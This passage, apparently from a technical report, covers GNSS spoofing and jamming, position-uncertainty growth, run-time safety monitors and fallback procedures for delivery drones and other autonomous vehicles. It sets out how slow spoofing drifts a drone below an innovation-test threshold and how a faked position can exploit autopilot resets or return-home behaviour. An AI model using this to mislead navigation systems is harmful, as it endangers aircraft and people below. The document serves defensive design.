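Here ν is the innovation, with an east and a north component, and νᵀ is the same pair of numbers written as a row. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how large the innovation should normally be, given the errors in both the prediction and GNSS. If those errors are independent and equally large in both directions, with a combined standard deviation of s metres, the formula becomes:

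q = (east difference² + north difference²) / s²

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres in each direction and GNSS has one of 4 metres. Then s is √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres, and a sudden 20-metre jump gives q = 16. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that q exceeds a threshold T for a genuine measurement is e^(−T/2). A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives false alarms in 1% of tests.

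Slow spoofing can pass this test because the filter keeps moving its estimate towards the false position. With the errors above, each update closes 36% of the gap between the two (3² divided by 5²). If an attacker moves the false position sideways by 0.5 metres every second, the gap settles at 1.4 metres, where 36% of it equals 0.5 metres. This gives q = 0.08, far below the threshold. After 1,000 seconds the false position is 500 metres off. Because the autopilot keeps the false position on the centreline, the real drone is at the edge of its corridor, while the filter still reports an uncertainty of a few metres.

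Averaging over time makes a slow attack easier to detect. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes one method that averages the normalised innovations over a window and another that averages the measurements before testing them. In the example, averaging 100 independent measurements would reduce the random error from 5 metres to 0.5, and the steady 1.4-metre gap would begin to stand out, but by then the drone would be 50 metres off course. Early detectors were slow even with cruder attacks. One took 15 seconds to detect a false position moving at 5 metres per second, and another, on a ground vehicle, took three minutes.

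An attacker can make spoofing harder to detect by making the false position drift more slowly. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports that an innovation monitor missed nearly all of the slowest drifts in its tests and gave more false alarms than intended, though the number of runs was small. Slow drift matters more on longer journeys. At 0.05 metres per second, spoofing would move the medical drone only 75 metres in 25 minutes, which its corridor allows for, but it would move a ship more than 4 km in a day.

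Even a sudden jump in position may succeed if the attacker sustains it. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot ignores GNSS positions that differ too much from the inertial prediction, but after about 7 seconds it usually resets its estimate to GNSS. The reset makes sense after an accidental glitch, because a small drone's inertial estimate soon becomes less accurate than GNSS, but under spoofing it means accepting the false position. A separate failsafe lands the drone when two of three measures of disagreement (position, velocity and compass) stay too high for a second, but a false position with a plausible velocity might raise only one of them.

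### False alarms and late detection

The threshold of 9.2 would produce about 15 false alarms on a 25-minute leg with one test a second. Raising it to 27.6 would reduce that to about one false alarm every 670 legs. The smallest sudden jump that the test reliably detects would increase from about 15 metres to 26, which is a small change in a corridor 1 km wide. These figures are calculated for normally distributed errors, but reflections from buildings produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. For a similar reason, Kriezis and colleagues widened their fitted distribution until it covered all their undisturbed data.

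The higher threshold does more harm when an attack is slow. According to ArduPilot's documentation, a drone with a bad compass or GPS position flies further before it lands if the setting is less sensitive, but a more sensitive setting may make it land unnecessarily during a hard manoeuvre.

Late detection can also introduce errors into the inertial navigation that a drone uses as a backup. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that an aircraft's inertial system accumulates errors when it receives false positions. A drone that stops using GNSS after a minute of spoofing may therefore start inertial navigation with the wrong position and velocity. One remedy is to keep a separate estimate that GNSS never corrects.

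The detector's sensitivity should depend on what the drone does after an alarm. A false alarm only makes a drone with a working camera navigate less accurately for a while, but it ends the delivery if the drone has no backup. An operator can set a low threshold for ceasing to use GNSS and a higher one for abandoning the delivery, so that a brief disturbance doesn't make a drone carrying medicines land in a field.

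The software also needs a rule for trusting GNSS again. PX4 resumes the mission if a receiver fault clears during the initial hold, but once the drone has started to return or land, it continues to do so even if the fault clears. Under ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing GNSS, then heads home on its remaining sensors and keeps going home even if GNSS recovers. This prevents repeated switching when jamming comes and goes. Spoofing is another reason for caution, because a returning signal may be false.

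### How position uncertainty grows

Once the drone stops using GNSS, its position uncertainty grows at a rate that depends on the remaining sensors. An accelerometer may have a bias, a small constant error that it reports as real acceleration. Adding up acceleration gives velocity, so the velocity error grows in proportion to time. Adding up velocity gives position, so the position error grows with the square of time:

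position error = ½ × b × t²

If the bias b is one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.0098 metres per second squared, the position error is about half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 400 metres after about 286 seconds. With a tenth of that bias, the error reaches 400 metres after 15 minutes, which is still too soon for a 25-minute leg.

One thousandth of g is an optimistic figure for a small drone. *Literature Review of PNT and GNSS Threats and Vulnerabilities to HATS* (Ahmed, 2022) lists sensor grades that place it at the poor end of the range for aircraft navigation and well inside the range for "tactical" military sensors. Ahmed adds that the grades have no agreed standard definitions.

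The formula leaves out several other errors. If the drone's velocity estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres per second when GNSS fails, that adds 143 metres over 286 seconds. Gyroscope errors can be worse. They gradually tilt the drone's estimate of level, so its navigation system counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration, and the resulting position error grows with the cube of time. A steady gyroscope error of 10 degrees an hour, typical of a cheap industrial sensor, would produce a 400-metre error after about 170 seconds even with a perfect accelerometer. Ahmed also lists scale errors, misaligned axes and random noise. These errors help explain why ArduPilot's documentation allows only 10 to 30 seconds of purely inertial flight.

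A camera can track features on the ground from one image to the next and add up the movement. The position error then grows roughly with distance flown instead of with time squared. At 1% of the distance, the error would be 300 metres after 30 km.

This model has gaps too. It assumes that the camera always has something to track, which fails over water, over snow or in fog. It also assumes an accurate heading. A constant heading error of one degree would put the drone 520 metres to one side after 30 km, so keeping total drift to 1% requires a heading accurate to about half a degree. Height errors matter as well, because the software uses height to convert movement in the image into metres. Finally, the envelope requires a radius that contains the drone with 99% probability, so the operator has to use the bias or drift that the sensors exceed in only 1% of cases, rather than the typical drift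 of 1%.

### Fixes that stop the growth

Inertial navigation and visual tracking measure movement from a starting point, so their errors accumulate. Other methods give the vehicle a fresh position, or fix, by comparing what it senses with a map. A camera can match the ground with stored satellite images, a radar can match the shape of the terrain, and a magnetometer can match local variations in the Earth's magnetic field. ASSURE, a group of American universities that studies drones for the FAA, tested backups including magnetic and mobile-network navigation under jamming and spoofing. It rated those two highly overall, though their results varied on individual criteria.

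The Belfer Center paper combines several methods in a browser demonstrator called loc8. At each checkpoint the model first tries to match camera images, with an assumed error of about 6 metres. If that fails it tries terrain (28 metres), then magnetism (95 metres). If all three fail, it continues on inertial sensors until the next checkpoint. In one run, a simulated drone flew 25.26 km under complete cloud cover with 44 checkpoints. Terrain supplied 31 fixes, magnetism 10 and images none, leaving three checkpoints without a fix. The paper reports a fix rate of 93% and a median error of 21 metres.

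These results come mostly from the assumptions. The paper sets the chance of a terrain fix at about 0.78 and describes the run as a single observation, not a flight test. Terrain matching supplied most of the fixes, although the simulated route crosses Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea, which is almost entirely water, and the paper warns that the method works poorly over flat ground. The median error is also lower than the error assumed for either method that supplied fixes, and the paper doesn't explain why. Spoofing was outside the paper's scope.

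The checkpoints are about 570 metres apart, which the medical drone covers in 29 seconds. In that time, an accelerometer bias of one thousandth of g adds only about 4 metres of position error, so a drone that gets regular fixes doesn't need excellent inertial sensors.

Image matching has been tested in real flights. *When the Satellites Go Quiet, Something Else Has to Fly the Aircraft* reports that the Technology Innovation Institute's system for fixed-wing drones kept its error below 50 metres over more than 50 km without GNSS. When the images stop matching, the system switches to visual tracking and then to inertial sensors, returning to image matching when it can. The error figure comes from the developer and applies at altitudes above 500 metres, whereas the medical drone flies at 60 to 120 metres and sees a much smaller patch of ground. Roura also acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and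 dust block the camera's view, and that shifting dunes or new buildings make the stored images outdated.

### The monitor and its boundary rule

The drone still has to act on its growing uncertainty, and the software that plans its route may be too complex for anyone to prove that it always will. A run-time monitor reduces the need for that proof. The planner proposes a manoeuvre, a much simpler program checks it, and a fallback controller takes over if the manoeuvre fails the check. The simpler program only has to establish that the fallback controller could still keep the drone inside its limits after the manoeuvre, not judge whether the manoeuvre is a good one.

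For a boundary, this requires one comparison:

distance to boundary > position uncertainty + distance needed to react and turn

The monitor calculates the distance from the drone's estimated position to the nearest edge of the permitted area. It allows for uncertainty in that estimate, since the drone may be closer to the edge than it appears, and for the distance the drone travels before it can change course.

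For the medical drone, 100 metres is a reasonable reaction margin. PX4's documentation gives a multicopter's stopping distance as its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 67 metres, and a delay of 1.5 seconds adds 30 metres. A tailwind or a damaged motor would add more.

On the centreline, the drone is 500 metres from either edge. With a 100-metre reaction margin, it may continue as long as its position uncertainty stays below 400 metres. The table covers the case where the drone loses GNSS as it leaves the depot.

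| Time since last fix | Distance flown | Inertial uncertainty plus margin | Visual uncertainty plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.2 km | 118 m | 112 m |
| 175 s | 3.5 km | 250 m | 135 m |
| 286 s | 5.7 km | 500 m | 157 m |
| 750 s | 15 km | more than 500 m | 250 m |
| 1,500 s | 30 km | more than 500 m | 400 m |

On inertial navigation, the drone must leave its task after about 286 seconds. It could complete the leg only if it lost GNSS within the last 5.7 km. On visual tracking it can fly the whole outbound leg with 100 metres to spare. To land at the hospital, it would then have to find the painted marker by camera, possibly from 300 metres away.

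The envelope drawn up for this flight is stricter than the boundary rule. It caps position uncertainty at 150 metres, which the drone would reach after 175 seconds on inertial navigation or 15 km on visual tracking. To let the drone finish on visual tracking alone, the issuer would have to raise the cap to more than 300 metres. The issuer could do this for the rest of the route but keep a lower cap near the school at kilometre 12. If the school is 400 metres from the centreline, its 150-metre exclusion zone begins 250 metres from the centreline, and the reaction margin leaves exactly 150 metres for uncertainty. The 20-minute limit on time without contact applies separately, and would run out at kilometre 24 if the link also failed at the depot.

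The navigation error keeps growing after the aircraft leaves its task. After two more minutes on inertial navigation, the uncertainty would be about 800 metres, wider than the corridor. If the fallback controller has to fly to a landing site, the monitor must act early enough to allow for the error added during that flight.

PX4 implements part of this rule. Its ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner boundary that triggers a milder response, such as hovering, before the drone reaches the outer one. According to the documentation, the gap between them should be larger than the stopping distance to allow for wind and position uncertainty. The gap is a fixed setting, so the operator has to choose it for the largest uncertainty at which the drone may still fly. With an uncertainty cap of 150 metres and a reaction margin of 100 metres,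 the gap should be at least 250 metres.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, which Sha described as "using simplicity to control complexity", a simple, thoroughly checked controller protects the system from a more capable controller that nobody can fully check.

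The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It places the untrusted planner, or "complex function", among four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, a switch that changes control, and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft in a safe state. The trusted parts must meet the safety standard that the planner would otherwise have to meet, which costs much less if they are simple. According to ASTM, this arrangement also lets a manufacturer update the planner with fewer changes to the aircraft's approval.

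Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a test called coverage. For every condition in which the planner may operate, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can respond. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the planner to operate in that condition. Denial is hard to cover because it can disable the recovery function too. During jamming, neither a controller that flies back to the depot by GNSS nor a pilot on the ground provides coverage, although the standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function.

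Most designs require engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) explores removing that requirement and relying on checks during operation. This could allow more capable fallbacks, but a drone without GNSS would then depend even more on checks that use its uncertain position estimate.

### A monitor for two sources of position

A monitor can also select which position sensor to rely on. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, SAFECOMP 2026) describes one for a self-driving car. The car gets one position estimate from GNSS about once a second and another from a pair of cameras five times a second. Neural networks find and match features in the camera images, and their mistakes are hard to predict, so conventional rules check both sources before a Kalman filter combines them.

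Some rules block a source completely. For GNSS, the monitor uses the protection level, a radius that should contain the true position except with a probability of two in a billion. It blocks GNSS if this radius reaches a threshold based on the width of the road. As with the boundary rule, the permitted uncertainty depends on the space available. The monitor blocks the camera estimate if an image freezes for two seconds or a camera stops responding for ten. In poor light, it keeps the camera estimate running but switches to a different neural network. If both sources fail, it sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

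A source that passes these checks gets a weight between 0 and 1. The GNSS weight falls when the protection level rises well above its average over the last 20 readings. The camera weight falls when the software finds far fewer features than it did recently, takes much longer to find them or reports a sudden rise in uncertainty. The monitor uses the lowest of the three camera scores, so one low score is enough to reduce the weight.

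In 360 simulated drives, each with one deliberate fault, the system's median root-mean-square position error was 4.9 metres, compared with 6.1 metres for fixed weights and 20.1 metres for GNSS alone. The system has no inertial sensor, so it has no backup when both sources fail.

Comparing each reading with a recent average has the same weakness as the innovation test. If the protection level rises slowly, the average rises with it and the weight hardly changes, so only the fixed threshold will catch the problem. Spoofing might escape that threshold too, because a receiver that accepts false signals can report a small protection level around a false position. Comparing the GNSS position with the camera estimate would be the most direct way to find such an error, but the rules that Gomez and colleagues list don't include this check.

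### When the monitor shares the planner's position

A monitor that takes its position from the planner can miss a boundary crossing, even if its code is provably correct, because it inherits the planner's position error. Under the slow spoofing described earlier, the planner steers the drone sideways at 0.5 metres per second while reporting that it is on the centreline. The monitor uses that reported position to calculate that the edge is 500 metres away, with an uncertainty of a few metres, and approves every manoeuvre. After 1,000 seconds the drone crosses the boundary without an alarm.

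Nagarajan and colleagues write that designers should protect the safety monitor from corruption by unassured data, which is partly why the input manager exists. Certifying the GNSS receiver doesn't solve the problem, since a spoofed receiver may be working as designed. PX4 lets the operator base the geofence on either the autopilot's combined position estimate or the raw GPS position, but spoofing can affect both.

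The monitor needs a position estimate that doesn't rely on GNSS. Suppose that it starts from the known position of the depot and uses visual tracking with a drift of at most 1%. At 20 metres per second, its uncertainty grows by 0.2 metres every second. Under the same attack, visual tracking shows the drone moving away from the centreline by 0.5 metres every second. The boundary rule then becomes:

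500 − 0.5t > 0.2t + 100

This stops being true after about 570 seconds. The drone is then about 286 metres from the centreline according to the camera. It is at most 400 metres away, so it still has its 100-metre reaction margin. Comparing the two estimates directly could reveal the attack much sooner.

This protection can cause false alarms. If GNSS is accurate but visual tracking drifts sideways by its full 1%, the monitor will wrongly calculate that the drone is leaving the corridor and end the delivery at kilometre 20. More accurate tracking or an occasional fix from a map would reduce the problem. Inertial sensors alone can't provide the independent estimate for the whole leg, because after 286 seconds their uncertainty takes up the whole corridor, and correcting them with GNSS would reintroduce the false position.

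## Choosing safe states and the order of fallback

Once the monitor has ended a task, the vehicle needs a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without command at acceptable risk to people. A survey robot on an empty site can reach one by stopping. The delivery drone can't reach one in the air, because its battery will run out, so all its fallbacks have to end on the ground.

### Safe states for six kinds of vehicle

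| Vehicle | Usual safe state | What it needs | How long it lasts | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor drone | Lands at a known site, or descends where it is | Position to reach a site; only height and balance to descend | Minutes in the air, indefinitely on the ground | People and traffic below |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circles, then flies to a runway or descends | Balance and airspeed to circle; position to reach a runway | Until fuel or charge runs out | Other aircraft, then people below |
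| Driverless car | Pulls over, or stops in its lane if it can't | Cameras or other sensors that see the road | Hours, until someone moves it | Passengers, other drivers, anyone waiting for an ambulance |
| Ship | Slows and keeps clear of traffic, then anchors or holds position | Radar and depth; a position source to hold still under power | Days | Other crews, and the coast if it drifts ashore |
| Underwater vehicle | Drops a weight and floats to the surface | A depth sensor and no radio signal | Days, until its locating beacon runs down | Small boats above it |
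| Spacecraft | Turns its solar panels to the Sun, shuts down instruments and waits | Sun sensors and gyroscopes | Weeks or months | Usually nobody; other satellites if it can't dodge them |

Which state is safe depends as much on the surroundings as on the type of vehicle. ArduPilot's software for ground vehicles stops them when the position estimate fails, which is safe in a field but dangerous on a level crossing. A ship drifting in mid-ocean may be in no danger for days, but near the coast a current of 1 metre per second would carry it onto rocks 2 km away in 33 minutes. The issuer therefore has to choose a safe state for each part of the route.

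A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so if it loses every position estimate, PX4 makes it circle at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the estimate recovers, and then descend. Without knowing its position, the aircraft can't correct for wind, so the circle drifts. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 15 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 150 metres. An aircraft that starts circling from the centre of the medical drone's corridor would reach about 300 metres to one side, and a crosswind of 5 metres per second in that direction would push the circle over the edge in about 40 seconds.

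A multirotor has a similar problem. A descent from 120 metres at 2 metres per second takes a minute, and in that time the same wind would carry it 300 metres. If it can safely descend at 5 metres per second to a height of 20 metres and then slow to 1 metre per second, the descent takes 40 seconds and the drift falls to 200 metres.

### Triggers, timers and priorities

Every fallback needs a trigger, a delay and an action. The right delay depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. PX4's documentation recommends a short timeout for loss of manual control, because the aircraft keeps using the pilot's last stick positions until the timeout expires. The hold that follows can be longer on long-range flights, so that brief dropouts don't end them.

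When several losses occur at once, they may trigger different actions. PX4 ranks its actions from least to most severe: warn, hold, return, land, switch off the motors, and terminate the flight, which can release a parachute. It takes the most severe action triggered. If loss of manual control triggers a return and loss of the ground station triggers a landing, the aircraft lands. The ranking reflects how drastically an action ends the flight, not how much danger it creates, so the aircraft would land even if it were over a lake and could easily fly home.

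For loss of position, PX4 also checks whether each action is possible. In autonomous flight it tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it has only a local estimate of its movement, it lands, and if it has no estimate, it descends. The envelope's list of fallbacks needs the same check, so that the vehicle takes the first one it can still carry out.

Some failsafes stop working without a valid global position. PX4 can compare the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to fly home, and turn the aircraft back while it can still get there. If the position is lost, this check never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive. The aircraft is then protected only by fixed battery levels, which are the same whether it is 500 metres or 25 km from home. When GNSS fails, the medical drone should therefore use its camera-based position to calculate the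 battery reserve it needs to reach a field.

Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. PX4 doesn't check whether alternative landing points lie inside the inner geofence. An aircraft heading for a landing point too close to the edge may trigger the geofence on the way and hover there instead of landing. PX4 also has an optional flight-time limit that sends the aircraft home, which would be a poor choice for a delivery drone 2 km from the hospital and 28 km from the depot.

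### Different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode

Suppose the drone diverts when its position uncertainty rises above 150 metres and resumes the delivery when it falls below 150. If occasional map fixes keep the uncertainty moving between 145 and 155 metres, the drone will repeatedly turn round, using up its battery without reaching either destination. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which here means setting a stricter condition for resuming the delivery than for continuing it. The drone might resume only after its uncertainty has stayed below 100 metres for 30 seconds.

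The same method can determine when the drone resumes using GNSS. The drone could stop using GNSS when the disagreement score from the innovation test exceeds 27.6, and resume only after the score stays below 9.2 for 30 consecutive one-second tests. An undisturbed receiver passes each test 99% of the time and would need about 35 seconds on average to pass 30 in a row. A jammer that switches on every 20 seconds would keep the drone on its camera throughout, which is better than switching back and forth between the camera and GNSS.

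PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes an experimental mode for this kind of intermittent loss. The aircraft stops using unreliable GNSS but continues its mission, as long as it has another source of position or velocity. It uses GNSS again once checks indicate that the signal is reliable, though it may jerk if its own estimate has drifted. The developers warn that the mode has had little real-world testing.

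A diversion needs an even stricter rule. Once the medical drone has turned towards a field, it should land there even if the signals recover, unless the operator sends a signed instruction to continue. Others find it hard to avoid a drone that changes destination in flight.

### What current drones do

Lamprecht's *Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link* gives DroneUp's draft procedure for losing GPS and the command link together. The autopilot lands the aircraft immediately. The aircraft can't hold its position, so it drifts as it descends, faster in stronger wind, and the manual lists minor injuries and damage to other aircraft as possible results. If the aircraft hits something and tips beyond set limits, a parachute opens. The pilot announces the loss and, if the link hasn't returned after 15 seconds, records the last known battery level, altitude, time, heading and speed before the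 crew goes to look for the aircraft.

Landing at once limits how far a lost drone can stray and needs no radio signal. It suits farmland much better than a city, and Lamprecht's procedure doesn't mention a camera that could steer the aircraft away from people.

DJI's drones depend more on their pilots. According to DroneXL, which draws on DJI's manuals, a drone that loses both GPS and its vision system enters a mode that keeps it level but lets it drift with the wind. The switch happens after about 3 to 11 seconds, depending on the model. DJI advises pilots to keep the aircraft in sight and land it by hand, but they can't land it this way if the link is jammed too. Some of its commercial models also won't climb above about 30 metres when GNSS is weak, or 3 metres in the dark, which would conflict with the medical drone's minimum height of 60 metres.

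ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft also relies on the pilot if it loses position in certain hovering modes. It holds altitude and lets the pilot fly home manually. Its multirotor software depends less on the pilot. The ArduPilot failsafe that flies home on the remaining sensors has a time limit, after which the aircraft lands wherever it is. With a 30-second limit, this failsafe would help the medical drone only near the depot.

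The American manufacturer Skydio offers a better fallback for an aircraft with good cameras. Skydio (2024) describes a lost-link procedure for its X10 drone that begins with a timeout set by the operator. During the timeout, the aircraft continues its automated task, or hovers if it was being flown manually. It then returns and lands, or hovers if the operator has chosen that. The operator can choose whether the aircraft returns by vision or by GPS, and it plans a path around obstacles it has seen.

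If the operator hasn't set a home point, the X10 returns to the last place where it tracked a subject since launch, or to its take-off point if it tracked none. A police drone that had been following a car might therefore land where it last tracked the car. An issuer who wants to approve every landing site has to set the home point.

### Returning home on a false position

Returning home makes sense when only the link has failed, because the drone usually regains contact as it approaches its operator. It is dangerous when the drone's navigation signals are being spoofed. If the receiver reports a position 2 km north of the true one, a drone steering for the depot will end up 2 km south of it, while its software reports that it has arrived. An attacker who changes the false position during the flight can influence where the drone lands.

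The attacker may also be able to trigger the return by faking a position outside the geofence. PX4 plans its return route around prohibited areas, but with a false position it could follow that route on the map while actually flying over the school. Waiting briefly doesn't help either, because ArduPilot soon resets its position estimate to the false one.

Even a pilot who regains contact can send the aircraft home on a false position. In DroneUp's procedure, the pilot checks that the aircraft has a full GPS lock (20 or more satellites) and then orders it home. That check would detect jamming, but a spoofer that imitates several satellite systems might pass it. The pilot should compare the reported position with the camera view before ordering the return. Onboard software should return the aircraft only on a position estimate that excludes the suspect GNSS data, and should land it only where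 it detects the expected marker.

### A fallback order for the delivery drone

The medical drone's envelope already lists its fallback sites, so only the timers remain to be set. The following example sets them for a drone that leaves at 10:00, loses both signals at 10:11 and flies into fog at 10:14. The times are illustrative and ignore the initial climb.

| Time | Position | Event | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
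| 10:11:00 | km 13.2 | Jamming cuts both signals | None yet |
| 10:11:02 | km 13.2 | GNSS fails two tests | Ignore GNSS, follow the ground by camera and continue |
| 10:11:05 | km 13.3 | Fifth heartbeat missed | Record the link as lost and continue until 10:31 at the latest |
| 10:14:00 | km 16.8 | Fog hides the ground | Continue on inertial sensors for up to 5 seconds |
| 10:14:05 | km 16.9 | The ground is still hidden | End the delivery and turn back towards the field at km 15 |
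| 10:14:15 | km 16.8 | The camera sees the ground again | Keep diverting, now by camera |
| 10:15:45 | km 15 | The drone arrives over the field | Hover for up to 60 seconds and look for the painted marker |
| 10:16:45 | km 15 | No marker found | Fly to the field at km 10, arriving at about 10:21 |

The 5-second timer allows for a shadow or a featureless patch of ground that briefly interferes with the camera. The drone turns back because its camera was working there a few seconds earlier. The next field ahead is also farther away, at km 20, and may be in the same fog.

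If the ground were still hidden at 10:14:30, the drone would have flown on inertial sensors for 30 seconds, about the realistic limit for a small aircraft. It would then descend on the spot. The envelope requires it to steer by camera away from people and roads, but in fog the camera may show nothing until the drone is near the ground. The last fallback has to work without any external signal, and the issuer has to judge whether the land below makes such a descent acceptable.

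Without the fog, position uncertainty would reach the 150-metre cap at about 10:23:30, when the drone was 1.8 km from the hospital. That would formally end the delivery, but the hospital would be the first fallback site, so the drone would still arrive there at 10:25. Its box would be locked, and staff would need the operator's authorisation to open it. An immediate landing at km 13.2 would have left the medicines almost 17 km from the hospital.

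### A fleet that stopped together

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at intersections across the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage had also disrupted mobile networks, and raised the possibility that the cars had lost contact with remote staff.

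Waymo gave a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed. For a waiting car, the backlog had much the same effect as a jammed link.

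Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were dark from noon, but there was little trouble at first. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. It recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without help, though some had other causes, such as traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

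The sudden change after five hours is typical of a queue. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute, waits stay short when 50 arrive each minute, but when 70 arrive, about 100 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), its fleet had more than 2,500 cars across several cities, or about 36 for each assistant.

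The remaining 4% of stops did serious harm. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. (It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops.) At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

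The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether stopping in a live lane should count as a safe state. Engineering standards call such a state a "minimal risk condition", and Smith has argued for years that it needs a minimum standard. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order, which a system that treats every car separately cannot work out.

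Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars make. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark traffic signals with fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests surge. In March, the company told city supervisors that it had improved hotline training and begun ranking problems by urgency, but it wouldn't disclose when it would add capacity. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company now also keeps a line open for large events.

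Marking a blackout works much like an envelope, since someone decides in advance for a defined area. But the mark has to reach the cars before they lose contact. California's new rules also depend mostly on a working link. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that officials can also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. Of these measures, only the manual controls would help with a car that nobody can contact.

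The changes dealt with dark traffic lights, but other conditions can still affect many cars at once. In November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company suspended its San Francisco service before the next storms arrived (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Keeping a fleet parked is an effective fallback when the operator can see trouble coming, but jamming often starts without warning.

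A drone operator should plan for the same problem. If one jammer affects ten delivery drones, sending them all to the field at km 15 could cause a collision. The operator can assign each drone a different field or landing time in its envelope, so that the drones stay apart without communicating.

### Lost-link procedures and current rules

Air traffic controllers need time to move other aircraft out of the way when an uncrewed aircraft loses its link. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) used an FAA simulation to measure how much time they need. The uncrewed aircraft broadcast transponder code 7400 when it lost its link. Controllers received its planned route one or four minutes later, either on paper, by voice from the pilot or automatically on their screens. The aircraft made its first turn two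 or four minutes after they received it.

Controllers could wait four minutes for the route but preferred to wait only one, and they strongly preferred to receive it automatically. When they had only two minutes before the turn, they often didn't enter the new route in time. Thompson and colleagues recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more minutes before the aircraft turns.

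Together, the two intervals could mean six minutes of straight flight, or more than 7 km for the medical drone. That suits a large aircraft that has lost only its communications link, but a small drone that has also lost its position may be unable to fly straight for even one minute. The study covered en route traffic, which flies far above delivery drones, and states that it isn't FAA policy.

American rules still contain no general lost-link procedure for long-distance drone flights. Part 107, the rule for small drones, keeps most commercial flights within the operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The rule requires the pilot to ensure that a drone poses no undue hazard if control fails, but doesn't specify how. The FAA's planned rule for longer flights, Part 108, was due on 7 December 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches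 December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Until it takes effect, operators need individual approval for such flights, and the conditions may differ between approvals.

Many other countries approve complex flights under a framework called SORA, which divides fallback into two stages. An aircraft that leaves its planned area carries out a contingency procedure, such as holding or returning. If it also leaves the surrounding buffer, it carries out an emergency procedure, typically ending the flight. PX4 models its two geofences on SORA. European Union product rules also require several classes of small drone to have a "reliable and predictable" way of recovering a lost link or ending the flight.

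### Forcing a predictable fallback

A predictable fallback can help an attacker. A thief who knows the medical drone's rules could jam it near km 13 and wait in the field at km 15. In a war, an enemy could jam a drone that always flies home and follow it to its operators. Attackers can often look up a drone's general fallback behaviour, since PX4 and ArduPilot publish theirs.

Air traffic control still has good reason to want predictability. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a graduate project for the research organisation MITRE, addressed the problem that differences between manufacturers' procedures made lost-link aircraft harder to predict. The controllers consulted before the FAA simulation wanted to know where an aircraft would go and how long it would wait before manoeuvring. Bystanders cannot track the drone on a screen, so they depend on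 it avoiding roads and landing where the operator has checked the ground.

These needs conflict less than they seem to. Controllers need the route of a particular aircraft, which the operator can send them privately before departure so that thieves don't get it. Bystanders need the drone to use only surveyed fields, but they don't need to know which one it will use. An operator can therefore publish the general rules and keep the list of sites confidential. A military operator can do the same with return points, changing them regularly and telling friendly air defences where they are so that they don't shoot down their own side's aircraft.

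Choosing at random between fields would give the cargo limited protection. With two fields in reach, a thief at one would still succeed half the time, and an accomplice at the other would remove the protection. Controllers would also have to clear two possible routes, unless the operator chose the field before departure and told them.

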